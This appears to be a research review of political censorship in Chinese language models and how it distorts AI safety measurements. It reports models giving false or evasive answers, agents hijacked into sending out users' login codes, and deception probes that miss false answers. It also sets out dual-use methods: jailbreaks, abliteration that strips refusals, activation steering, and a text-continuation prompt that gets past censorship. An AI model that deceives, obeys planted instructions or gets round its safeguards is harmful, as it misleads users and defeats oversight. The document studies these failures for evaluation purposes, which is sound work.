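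Censorship could also enter during pretraining. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* (Ahmed, Knockel and Greenstadt, 2025) points out that Chinese text online has been shaped by deletions, alterations and self-censorship. A model trained on it may rarely express views that censors remove, even if its developer never trained it to avoid them.

There is evidence that post-training plays a large part in Qwen2.5's censorship. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trained the base model to reproduce the assistant version's activations on harmless text. The two models' activations then matched on other kinds of prompt but diverged on politically sensitive Chinese topics. The same procedure left no such gap for Llama 2. Outside groups have also fine-tuned R1 to answer questions it used to suppress, with little loss of reasoning ability. *Six misconceptions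 about large language models* (2026) concludes that R1's censorship is more than a superficial layer over a neutral model, but is not permanent.

### Auditing omissions and approved answers

Counting refusals misses most of the censorship that Qiu and colleagues found. They asked R1 in Chinese to comment on 646 topics that Chinese censors had suppressed. Only 12 (1.9%) produced an error or an empty reply. On another 72 (11.1%), R1 discussed the topic in its chain of thought, but its answer contained none of the topic's keywords. These omissions were most common with legal institutions, politics and history, and never occurred with technology or the environment. Naseh and colleagues' definition of censorship would not cover these cases, because R1 wrote a chain of thought.

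To find subtler changes, Qiu and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 write an answer from each of R1's reasoning chains, then compared it with R1's own answer. On broad social topics, R1 used the word "government" less often than V3 in 77 cases and more often in 29. It used "innovation", a word common in the state newspaper People's Daily, more often in 49 cases and less often in 17. This is weaker evidence than the missing keywords. V3 has its own writing habits, which could explain some of the differences, and it is also a DeepSeek model, so its answers may be censored too. The study also used DeepSeek's API, so a filter could have altered some of R1's answers.

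*Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (Ko, 2026) put ten questions about Taiwan to 17 models in Chinese and English. R1 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Max passed none in either language, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 passed two in Chinese and one in English. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed all ten in both languages, and Llama 3.3 70B passed nine in each. France's Mistral Large 3 passed four in Chinese and three in English, fewer than the Chinese model MiniMax M2, which passed five and six.

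Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and the scoring reflects a position on the dispute over Taiwan's status. To pass, an answer had to acknowledge Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and avoid certain phrases, such as "One China principle". An answer that accurately described Beijing's claim could therefore fail.

DeepSeek's chat model passed five questions in Chinese but only one in English, and Ko interprets this as a sign of deliberate propaganda for foreign audiences. The evidence for this is weak. Ko reports a p-value of 0.046 for the difference, but an exact version of the same test, which is more reliable for so few questions, gives 0.125. Qwen2.5 72B and Kimi each had a gap of only one question between the languages.

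The most carefully controlled test is in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They wrote requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity and changed only the city names and the word for the government. Four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in a foreign democracy and 28.5% of those set in invented cities. Kimi helped plan a petition in a Canadian city but sent the user to official channels when the same petition was in a Chinese city.

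The models also refused requests to organise people more often than requests to express an opinion (59.7% against 32.6%). This was true even when the requests supported the government (53.7% against 23.6%). Research on Chinese social media has found a similar pattern, in which censors tolerate some criticism but suppress posts that could lead to collective action. The models were less selective than those censors, refusing 42% of requests that only criticised a government. When three of the models were asked to classify such requests, they correctly labelled 95.2% as not involving organising.

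When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models refused outright less often and deflected more, for example by adding heavy qualifications or recommending official channels. Deflections made up 23% of the Chinese answers and 2% of the English ones. Liu and colleagues counted blocks by the host company as refusals, so their results do not show how much of the censorship is in the weights.

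### Detecting a topic and choosing a response

Frank (2026), in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, proposes that the censorship works in three steps. The model detects that a topic is sensitive, a learned process that Frank calls routing selects a type of response, and the model writes that response. On this account, post-training mainly changes the routing.

Frank, chief scientist at MACE AI, first tested detection by training probes to distinguish 24 politically sensitive prompts from 24 matched harmless ones. The probes were 100% accurate in all nine open-weight models. But probes that separated food from technology were also 100% accurate, as were probes trained on randomly shuffled labels. With only 48 examples and thousands of numbers in each activation vector, a probe can separate almost any two groups.

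In a harder test, each probe was trained on five political topics and checked on a sixth. Accuracy at each model's best layer was between 93.8% and 100%, compared with about 50% for shuffled labels. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini reached 99.0%, so a model can represent these topics as sensitive without a Chinese developer's political training.

However, the models responded very differently. Two people reviewed 128 answers in Chinese to questions about subjects such as Tiananmen Square, Tibet and Xinjiang. The table shows the results for each model's 32 answers. Rows can add up to more than 100% because an answer can belong to several categories.

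| Model | Accurate | Propaganda | Evasion | Refusal | Wrong facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 3% | 94% | 12% | 0% | 22% |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 0% | 78% | 41% | 0% | 34% |
| Zhipu's GLM-4 9B | 88% | 0% | 3% | 12% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini | 34% | 9% | 59% | 0% | 19% |

Frank's Chinese set has only 16 prompts, so the 128 answers are a smaller sample than they appear. Half of them come from rerunning the prompts with an unrelated direction removed from the activations, which did not change the distribution of answers. The two models that produced the most propaganda are also related, since DeepSeek built its 7B distilled model on a Qwen2.5 model. The table is therefore better evidence of a difference in training between Zhipu and Alibaba than of Alibaba and DeepSeek independently arriving at the same policy.

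The language of a question also affects the response. Zhipu's reasoning model GLM-Z1 gave detailed, accurate answers to all 32 sensitive prompts in English, including provocative ones about Tiananmen Square, but refused 18.8% in Chinese. Qwen3 8B refused 12.5% in English and 25% in Chinese. Phi-4-mini showed the same change in refusals as GLM-Z1, which suggests that prompting in Chinese can make even a model without Chinese political training more cautious.

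Frank also had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash rate how closely the Chinese answers followed the Communist Party's line, from 1 for neutral to 5 for pure propaganda. Within the Qwen family, the refusal rate rose from 6.2% in Qwen2.5 7B to 25% in Qwen3 8B, then fell to 0% in two small Qwen3.5 models. The average rating of the answers each generation gave rose from 4.33 to 4.83 to 5.00. A test that counts only refusals would make Qwen3.5 look like the least censored of the three generations.

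These ratings are rough. In a related task, Gemini labelled 43 answers as politically evasive, and a human reviewer agreed with only 14 of those labels. No one has checked the two perfect scores of 5.00 by hand. But the change fits the Chinese standard, under which a model can fail for refusing too much.

### Testing whether the direction causes the censorship

To test whether the detected signal affects behaviour, Frank changed the activations directly. If *v* is the direction that separates sensitive from harmless prompts, scaled to length 1, the new activation is

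*h*′ = *h* − α(*h*·*v*)*v*

With α = 1, this removes the part of *h* that lies along *v*. Frank says the intervention restored accurate answers in GLM-4, Phi-4-mini and the distilled DeepSeek model. In the human-reviewed figures, accurate answers rose from 46.9% to 53.1% and evasive ones fell from 18.8% to 12.5%, a change of only two answers out of 32 in each case.

In Qwen3 8B, refusals disappeared, but most of the model's answers were wrong or incoherent. For example, it put Pearl Harbor in place of Tiananmen Square. Frank concludes that in this model the direction also carries knowledge of the events. Another explanation is that the intervention was too strong. Frank used values of α from 2 to 20, and refusals disappeared at 8. At that value the formula reverses the component along *v* and makes it seven times as large instead of removing it, which could damage a model's answers whatever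 the direction represents.

Frank also found that Qwen3 8B's direction has almost no similarity to GLM-4's (a cosine of 0.004) and took this as evidence that each lab builds its own routing. But networks trained separately have no common coordinate system, so their directions would normally be unrelated even if both models worked the same way.

### A gate and its amplifiers

In a second paper, Frank (2026), in *How Alignment Routes*, looked for the parts of Qwen3 8B that turn detection into refusal. The proposed mechanism has four steps:

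1. By layers 15 and 16, the activations carry a measurable signal that the prompt is sensitive.
2. In layer 17, one attention head, which Frank calls the gate, attends to the sensitive word and adds a signal to the activations. On a harmless prompt with the same grammar, it attends to punctuation.
3. Heads in layers 22 and 23, the amplifiers, strengthen that signal.
4. Heads closer to the output make the largest direct contributions to the wording of the refusal.

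The gate is easy to miss because it ranks only 292nd among the model's 1,152 heads by direct contribution to the refusal. Frank found it by swapping activations between 120 pairs of sensitive and harmless prompts. For each pair, he measured how much less likely the model was to continue the sensitive prompt as it would the harmless one. Giving the gate its "harmless" activation during a sensitive prompt closed 1.13% of this gap. Giving it its "sensitive" activation during a harmless prompt shifted the model 0.34% towards refusal. These effects are small, but none of 10,000 random reshufflings of the data produced a combined effect as large. Switching off the gate also weakened five of the six later heads he tested.

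Frank then ran the same tests on two American models, also with 120 prompt pairs each.

| Model | Gate's layer | Gap closed by the "harmless" activation | Shift from the "sensitive" activation | Later heads weakened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 17 | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 13 | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 13 | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The similar pattern in all three suggests that political refusal in Qwen3 uses much the same mechanism that other developers' refusal training produces. But the gate alone does not determine the response. Phi-4-mini still refused all 30 prompts with its gate switched off, and removing 26 heads across several layers reduced this to 18. In Gemma, switching off a group of heads reduced refusals only from 30 to 29.

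The search was also incomplete. Frank ran the swap test on only ten of Qwen3's heads. In nine more models, Frank identified possible gates but did not check whether later heads depend on them. The feed-forward parts of the network, which work alongside the attention heads, supply about 23% of the direct signal for refusal, and Frank has not traced how.

A larger limitation is that this circuit explains refusal, but the newest Qwen models in Frank's first paper rarely refuse. Researchers still largely cannot explain how a model goes from detecting a topic to writing an approved account of it. Qwen3 8B refused more often than the other Qwen models tested, so it may be a poor guide to how censorship works in Qwen3.5.

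### Political leanings in American models

American models have political leanings too. Ko cites a study that gave ChatGPT standard political questionnaires and found pro-environmental, left-libertarian views. Ko also cites a study of 43 models from the United States, Europe, China and the Middle East, which found that most leaned left or centre-left. On ordinary political questions, then, Chinese and American models often lean the same way.

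Some American models also treat China as a special case. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the four American models refused 22.9% of requests set in China and none of those set in a foreign democracy. They were 14.5 percentage points more likely to refuse requests to organise people than requests to express an opinion, while the gap for the Chinese models was 27.1 points.

Frank compared models' responses to 32 questions sensitive in China with their responses to matching questions about Western history, such as the Kent State shootings. Baidu's ERNIE and Qwen3 8B censored the China-sensitive questions 74 percentage points more often. Amazon's Nova had the next-largest gap, at 38 points, while the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were within ten points of zero. The gap for Kimi K2, another Chinese model, was 88 points in a first trial with eight questions but only 9 points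 with 32.

The countries' models therefore differ partly in degree, but they also differ in kind. A left-leaning model may argue for one policy over another, whereas political censorship makes a model withhold or falsify facts about particular events. Chinese law also gives developers a reason to train that behaviour, although Liu and colleagues caution that their experiment cannot show the law caused it.

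## When political training distorts a safety experiment, and when it serves as one

Few safety experiments ask about Tiananmen Square or Taiwan, but a model's political censorship can still confound their results when researchers mistake it for the effect they are studying. Some researchers have used the censorship deliberately, because a model that withholds facts it has learned is good for testing lie detectors.

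### How censorship gets into a result

Many studies of refusal use the refusal direction, a steering vector computed from harmful and harmless requests. In a censored model, the same direction may also affect political answers. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, tested copies of Qwen3 models from which others had removed this direction. Over ten attempts per question, the edited 32B model gave 85.7% of the expected facts about sensitive Chinese topics, compared with 68.8% for the original. The editing also involved light fine-tuning, which can weaken censorship by itself. Still, a researcher who tests such a direction on a mixture of weapons requests and political questions may be measuring the effects of safety training and political training at once.

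A few sensitive questions can also lower an honesty score. Suppose a model averages 90 out of 100 on ordinary questions, and 5 of the 100 questions in a test are on censored topics. DeepSeek's R1-0528 averaged 15.3 on such topics in Casademunt and colleagues' tests. At that rate, the overall score would be

(95 × 90 + 5 × 15.3) / 100 = 86.3

The five questions lowered the model's score by 3.7 points. With Qwen3 32B's average of 42.8, the drop would be 2.4 points. These are close to worst cases, because the researchers chose questions that Qwen3 32B had answered badly.

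If each answer is either right or wrong, the random error of a 100-question test is about 3 points, so a 3.7-point loss from censorship is easy to overlook. In a 1,000-question test with the same share of sensitive questions, the random error falls to about 1 point, but the loss is still 3.7 points. A training method that only undid the censorship would raise the score by the same amount and could pass for a general improvement in honesty.

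Censorship can raise a safety score too. In *InfoOps Bench*, Quelle, Bright and colleagues (2026) asked 17 models to write social media posts promoting claims from Russian, Chinese and Iranian state media. To find out why some models declined, they also tested requests based on 50 uncontroversial political facts and 50 well-documented statements critical of China. DeepSeek V4 Flash complied with 96% of the uncontroversial requests and 18% of the critical ones, and Kimi K3 with 88% and 24%. Zhipu's GLM 5.2 complied with 99% and 92%, about the same gap as for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick (91% and 86%).

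Quelle and colleagues conclude that censorship inflates the safety scores of DeepSeek and Kimi. Their controls do not show by how much, because the main test used claims that state media were spreading, not criticism of China. Part of Kimi's gap came from the filter on Moonshot's API, which blocked 55 of the 200 critical prompts.

If a probe's training examples include many censored answers, most of the false statements may be about Chinese politics, and the probe can score well by recognising the subject. A probe trained on other lies may misjudge political answers. Casademunt and colleagues trained one on statements that followed an instruction to be accurate or inaccurate. It flagged 86% of Qwen3 32B's false answers about sensitive topics, but also 43% of the truthful ones.

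Researchers often have one language model grade another's answers. A censored judge might accept false political claims, though this danger may be smaller than it sounds. When Qwen3 32B judged its own answers as if another model had written them, it caught 80.9% of the false ones and wrongly flagged 8.3% of the truthful ones. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini caught 89.8% and wrongly flagged 6.1%. Western judges aren't neutral either. In *Geopolitical alignment* (2026), GPT-5 rated policies about 82 on average when the United States or the European Union endorsed them, 70 when China did and 66 when Russia did. Claude Sonnet and Gemini also rated Western-endorsed policies higher.

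Censorship can also spread through training data. Casademunt and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3 models on Alpaca, a general set of chat questions and answers, which made them more truthful about sensitive topics. Fine-tuning on the same questions with answers written by DeepSeek made them less truthful. A researcher who uses DeepSeek to write training examples could therefore unintentionally change a model's honesty on political topics.

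### CrowdStrike's experiment on insecure code

CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) suggests that political training can affect a model's nonpolitical work. The American security company tested DeepSeek-R1 on 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of a system prompt. Each version told the model whom the code was for, such as "a financial institution", and some added a phrase such as "based in Tibet" or "run by the Falun Gong". The company ran each combination five times, so every model in the study received 30,250 prompts.

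A language model rated the security of each answer from 1 to 5. On 85 answers that a person had also rated, it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy. CrowdStrike ran R1's weights directly, so filters on DeepSeek's servers could not affect the results.

When prompts contained no added phrase, R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time, compared with 16% for a Western open model, according to Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security. When the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, R1's rate rose to 27.2%. CrowdStrike describes this as an increase of almost 50% relative to the baseline, which is an absolute rise of 8.2 percentage points. R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45% of cases, while Western models almost always wrote it. R1 sometimes refused after planning the whole program in its chain of thought.

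CrowdStrike's comparisons included neutral phrases such as "for a healthcare provider", the phrase "run by the Islamic State", and two Western open models that it did not name. In a follow-up, the websites R1 built for Uyghurs repeatedly had severe security flaws, including an administration page that anyone could open. A website for a football fan club had less serious flaws.

The main result is statistically weaker than it looks. Each version of the prompt produced 250 answers, and if the baseline also rests on 250, the rise of 8.2 points is about 2.2 standard errors, which chance would produce about 3% of the time. But comparing 120 versions with a baseline would give about six results below the usual 5% threshold even if no phrase had any effect. CrowdStrike does not explain how it allowed for this. It did find significant increases for several related phrases, about Falun Gong, Uyghurs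 and Tibet, and chance is less likely to explain that pattern.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code on purpose. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate words such as "Uyghurs" with bad things, and that this association led it to write insecure code, a form of emergent misalignment. The company says it lacks the information to confirm this. It also has a commercial interest in the finding, since it sells security products and ends the report with an invitation to try them.

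The insecure code has other possible explanations. *Is Your Prompt Poisoning Code?* (2025) found that models write more vulnerable code when non-political prompts are less clear, complete or consistent. An irrelevant phrase could have a similar effect, though CrowdStrike's neutral phrases partly control for that. CrowdStrike's results for distilled models also fit its explanation poorly. The distilled Llama 70B often showed a stronger effect than R1 itself, yet Casademunt and colleagues left the same model out of their study because it gave false answers on sensitive topics far less often than R1. If political training caused the insecure code, the distilled model should probably have shown a weaker effect than R1.

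The one known attempt to repeat the experiment did not reproduce its result. A researcher in the MATS training programme for AI safety, writing as gersonkroiz, describes it in *Unsuccessful attempt at getting DeepSeek-R1 to generate more vulnerable code*. On 20 tasks with five runs each, two of CrowdStrike's phrases made no noticeable difference to how vulnerable the code was. A simpler yes-or-no judge found no difference either, and neither did a test on 282 samples from CyberSecEval 4, a security benchmark from Meta and CrowdStrike that checks code with fixed rules instead of a language model.

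The 20-task test was too small to be conclusive. With 100 answers per phrase, it would have detected an effect as large as CrowdStrike's only about a quarter of the time. Its judge also rated 85% of R1's code as vulnerable without any political phrase, which left little room for an increase. The CyberSecEval test is better evidence, because it would have detected the difference about two times in three if CrowdStrike's rates were right. But gersonkroiz warns that CrowdStrike left out many details of its method and that the people repeating it had no security background. The effect on code is therefore unconfirmed.

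### Censored models as natural liars

To test a lie detector, researchers need false answers from a model that has learned the correct ones. They usually train a model organism to lie, but lying trained in this way may be unusually easy to detect. Casademunt and colleagues instead used Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about subjects such as Falun Gong but sometimes answer correctly.

They had GPT-5.2 write 960 questions on 12 sensitive topics and kept the 100 that Qwen3 32B answered least accurately. They used 10 of these to tune their methods and the other 90 for the test. GPT-4.1 mini supplied more than 1,500 facts that good answers might contain, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash checked them. Gemini also scored each answer from 0 to 100 for accuracy and completeness. The table shows these honesty scores and the share of answers that contradicted at least one fact.

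| Method | Qwen3 32B: honesty score | Qwen3 32B: answers with a false claim | Qwen3-VL 8B: honesty score | Qwen3-VL 8B: answers with a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| Instruction to be truthful | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
| Fine-tuning on honest answers | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
| Continuing a text without the chat format | 62.9 | 16.9% | 34.8 | 29.4% |
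| 16 factual answers placed before the question | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini, for comparison | 94.0 | 3.9% | 94.0 | 3.9% |

For the text-continuation method, the researchers wrote a passage in which a "Chinese AI" evades the question, added a comment that an objective AI would answer differently, and let the model continue from the words "Unbiased AI:". The honesty fine-tuning used examples unrelated to China, yet it raised the share of facts the 8B model gave over ten attempts from 26% to 73%, so the model must have learned those facts earlier.

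Two of the methods also worked on much larger models. Having the model continue a text raised R1-0528's honesty score from 15.3 to 82.6 and Qwen3.5 397B's from 27.1 to 75.6. Placing factual answers before the question raised those models' scores to 76.9 and 50.5, respectively, and that of MiniMax-M2.5, another Chinese model, from 26.9 to 74.6. Casademunt and colleagues did not try steering or fine-tuning on these models because of their size. No method eliminated false answers.

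Some of these methods may disrupt censorship without making the model more honest. Placing unrelated chat answers before the question also helped, which suggests that much of the effect comes from filling the model's context. The methods might work less well on a scheming model, which would lie only when it had something to gain, whereas Qwen3 learned to give approved answers to anyone who asks. A method that fails on Qwen3 is unlikely to be reliable elsewhere, but success on Qwen3 is weaker evidence that a method will work on other models.

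For lie detection, Casademunt and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of false answers caught and truthful answers cleared. Guessing scores 50%. Qwen3 32B scored 86.3% when judging its own answers, compared with 91.8% for GPT-4.1 mini and 71.3% for the probe. On the 8B model's answers, the model itself scored 83.2%, GPT-4.1 mini 96.3% and the probe 82.7%. The paper describes self-judging as close to the best possible result, but the 8B model scored 13 points below GPT-4.1 mini. Asking the 8B model directly whether it had just said anything inaccurate scored 34.4%, worse than guessing.

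### Testing deception probes on censored answers

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, used the same 90 questions to test probes trained on far more data. Most of the 152,980 training transcripts came from other models, and the false statements in them contradict something earlier in the conversation or a well-known fact. Censored answers are a harder test, because a monitor that reads only the text and has the same censorship may not detect anything wrong.

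After each answer, the researchers added the question "Did you respond truthfully?" and compared the probe's scores for the replies "Yes" and "No". Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how likely each answer was to be false. All four probe designs had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on Kimi K3 and on Qwen3.5 models with 9 to 397 billion parameters, but between 0.61 and 0.80 on the Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion.

A monitor needs a threshold for raising an alarm as well as the ability to rank answers. Hollinsworth and colleagues set each threshold on honest examples from their own dataset. On the Qwen3.5 models from 9B up, two of the designs caught 86% to 100% of the false answers and wrongly flagged at most 4% of the honest ones. On Kimi K3, a set of simple linear probes caught only 17% of the false answers, although it had ranked the answers almost perfectly.

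These results cover only the clearest cases, the answers that the judge rated above 90 or below 10 out of 100. This left out 81% to 92% of each model's answers. The honest answers came from only 2 to 22 questions, depending on the model, so some of the apparent skill could reflect differences between questions. Comparing honest and false answers to the same question would rule this out. The paper also gives two figures for the share of Kimi K3's answers that were deceptive, 69% and 10.4%.

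How often a model appears to lie depends heavily on how lying is defined. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted 3.7% of Qwen3.5 397B's answers as deceptive. Casademunt and colleagues found a false claim in 43.8% of the same model's answers to the same questions, because they counted any answer that contradicted at least one fact.

### Which research questions are exposed

| Research topic | Exposure | Main reason |
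|---|---|---|
| Honesty and lie detection | High | False political answers change scores and training labels |
| Refusals and jailbreaks | High | Political refusals mix with refusals of harmful requests |
| Propaganda and political bias | High | Censorship changes the behaviour under study |
| Faithfulness of chains of thought | Moderate | R1 often skips its reasoning on censored questions |
| Security of generated code | Uncertain | CrowdStrike's result is unconfirmed |
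| Arithmetic reasoning, grammar, model compression | Very low | The tasks contain nothing a developer would want to censor |

Political training hardly affects studies of arithmetic because neither the problems nor the correct answers have political content. Similarly, in gersonkroiz's tests, R1 still appeared to solve programming problems normally when the prompt was hostile to the Chinese Communist Party. It began to refuse only when the prompt said that the company it worked for was affiliated with "a Falun Gong terrorist group".

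### Controls a paper can run

Researchers can check for most of these problems cheaply, and few of the checks require a second model:

- Mark every test item that touches on Chinese politics and report the score with and without those items.
- Add two small control sets like those of Quelle and colleagues, one of harmless political statements and one of accurate statements critical of China. With their four prompt wordings, this takes 400 answers per model.
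- Test the exact release used in the experiment. Naseh and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3 censored their 10,030 prompts much less often than R1. Some of that gap is to be expected, since they had kept only prompts that R1 censored.
- Compare the base model with its post-trained version, in more than one language. *It's the humans, not the data* (2026) traces geopolitical bias to post-training and finds that the language of the prompt amplifies it.
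- Have two judges from different countries grade a sample of the answers, and have a person read the ones on which they disagree.
- Steer the political behaviour directly. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) identified a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3, and tested it at 17 steering strengths on 30 sensitive questions. If changing such a feature also changes the result of a non-political experiment, censorship is probably contributing to it.

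A model's formatting habits can look like evasion when a test reads only the first token of an answer. On one multiple-choice question about a US-China dispute, *It's the humans, not the data* found that Qwen2.5 began its answer with "A" or "B" 99% of the time, while Zhipu's GLM-4 always began with a line break. When the researchers supplied the line break, GLM-4 chose an option at least 99% of the time.

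Invented country names are not a neutral control either. The same paper tested models on fictional countries whose names sounded English, Chinese, Arabic or Slavic, and the models' bias varied with the sound of the name.

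## Weak refusal training and what it does to safety measurements

Although Chinese models refuse too much on political topics, critics usually complain that they refuse too few ordinary harmful requests, such as those for malware or phishing emails. Most of the evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department office that tests AI models.

### CAISI's tests of DeepSeek

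On 30 September 2025, CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4). CAISI sent them overtly malicious requests combined with a common jailbreak. R1-0528, which CAISI considered the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives ranges of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models.

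CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than those built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker, which is known as agent hijacking. Press accounts have described DeepSeek as twelve times more vulnerable to jailbreaking instead. In one hijacking test, according to Ticong, agents running on R1 tried to send out a user's login codes in 37% of attempts, compared with 4% for the American models.

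In a jailbreak, the user is trying to get a harmful answer, whereas in a hijacking the user wants something harmless. CAISI defines hijacking as an attack that inserts malicious instructions into data the agent reads, such as an email or a website. Refusal training mainly targets jailbreaks. Resistance to hijacking depends more on whether the model keeps its user's instructions separate from the text it is processing. The press figure is nearly right by coincidence, because 94 divided by 8 is 11.75.

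Eric Hartford, who makes "uncensored" models, criticizes the evaluation in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*. He objects that CAISI left out open models such as Llama and Mistral, and argues that open models generally have fewer layers of protection than closed ones. He overlooks gpt-oss, which is open-weight, but the other three American models are closed. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can add filters around it, so a low compliance rate may reflect the filters as well as the training. CAISI gives a single rate for the American models, so readers can't see how gpt-oss did on its own. The gap between 94% and 8% is therefore a poor guide for a researcher choosing between Qwen and Llama, who would get the weights without filters either way.

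Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cited the evaluation as showing that reliance on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". This political use is a reason to look for independent tests, though the choice of questions alone is unlikely to explain a gap this wide.

### Newer models and other testers

CAISI's next two evaluations, of Kimi K2 Thinking in December 2025 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026, did not report how often the models refused harmful requests. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) did, with mixed results.

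CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly stated malicious purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than the other Chinese models, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI then gave it ten tasks that required building working exploits for known software flaws, with no openly malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 refused none of them, over as many as 300 messages per task.

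The American models in these tests were Opus 4.6, 4.7 and 4.8 and GPT-5.5, all closed, and CAISI ran them with their public filters on. It ran the Chinese models on its own servers without filters. This is a fair comparison of what the public can get from each model, but it does not isolate the effect of refusal training.

Other testers' results also depend heavily on the kind of request. The non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks in offensive hacking and dual-use biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. When Anthropic tested its successor, GLM-5.3, the model refused harmful requests about as often as Anthropic's own models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities*. Yet the security firm Irregular reported no refusals in its simulated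 attacks, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. A model can refuse openly malicious requests but help with the same work when it is described neutrally.

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint study by Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, found that the safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 did not stop it from attempting exploits or simulated attacks on a network.

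Chinese models also differ in how well they resist jailbreaks. Neo Research found that a three-year-old public jailbreak worked on DeepSeek V4 Pro but not on Qwen3.6-Max or Kimi K2.6, according to The Next Web's *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*. An article in Just Security, a law and policy publication, argues that no Chinese model would come close to meeting a standard that covers resistance to jailbreaks and hijacking, among other things. GLM-5.2 is a partial counterexample. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks that CAISI tried worked on it, and it withstood automated attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, though not for as long as the closed American ones.

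Country of origin has little to do with how open-weight models rank in tests by CL Security Labs, a commercial tester. It reports that attacks succeeded against Qwen3.5 397B 1.9% of the time, Kimi K2.5 4.1%, DeepSeek R1 7.1%, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b 9.0%, Qwen3 235B 13.1% and France's Mistral Small 13.2%. This is weak evidence about refusals because the attacks also include attempts to extract hidden prompts and corrupt an agent's data. R1's 7.1% is far below the rates of 95% and more in CAISI's tests, so the two sets of tests clearly measure different things. But the gap between Qwen3.5 and Qwen3 suggests that safety training differs across Qwen models.

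### How easily refusals come off

Anyone who has a model's weights can remove most of its refusals, so a good safety score describes only the version the developer released. When Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3, using a procedure called abliteration, the refusal rate fell to 6%, or 14% for the smaller Flash version. Two simple ways around the safeguards that left the weights unchanged succeeded 64% and 92% of the time. Anthropic sells closed models and benefits from doubts about open ones, but CAISI makes the same point. It tested only prompting, and calls its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

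American open-weight models have the same weakness. Zeng and colleagues, for example, used an amoral version of gpt-oss. Fine-tuning can also weaken refusals by accident, as it did in GPT-3.5 Turbo. Researchers therefore cannot assume that a derivative model refuses as often as the original, whichever country it came from.

### The effect of the baseline

Harmful compliance is the share of harmful requests that a model answers, and the baseline is that share before the researcher intervenes. Suppose model A's baseline is 60% and model B's is 5%. Of 100 test requests, both models refuse 40. Another 55 are blunt, and A answers them while B refuses. The last five are disguised well enough that both models answer them. The table shows the results of three invented experiments.

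| Condition | Model A: harmful answers per 100 requests | Model B: harmful answers per 100 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60 | 5 |
| With a filter that catches 50 of the 55 blunt requests | 10 | 5 |
| Under a jailbreak | 90 | 90 |
| After fine-tuning on harmless data | 65 | 65 |

The filter removes 83% of the harmful answers on model A and none on model B, because it catches only requests that B's refusal training already handles and misses the disguised ones that are hard to defend against. A paper that tested the filter only on A would report a strong defence, but a developer who added it to a model with good refusal training would gain nothing.

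The jailbreak has the opposite problem. Its success rate is 90% on both models, but on A the same requests without any jailbreak would have succeeded 60% of the time. A better measure is the share of initially refused requests that the attack unlocks, assuming that it loses none of the others. It uses the same formula as Domingues and colleagues' misalignment score:

(90 − 60) / (100 − 60) = 75% for A

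(90 − 5) / (100 − 5) = 89% for B

Model A complies with 60% of harmful requests without any jailbreak, so a jailbreak that did nothing would still have a "success rate" of 60% on it. An attack study on a model that hardly refuses may therefore show little about how well the attack works.

Fine-tuning raises harmful compliance by 60 points in B but only five in A, which had less safety training to erode. With 100 requests per condition, the random error in A's increase is about seven points, so the researcher would probably conclude that fine-tuning on harmless data is safe. Studies of emergent misalignment that count answers to harmful requests have the same problem, because compliance that starts high has less room to rise. Domingues and colleagues' formula corrects for this, but it cannot recover an effect hidden by random error.

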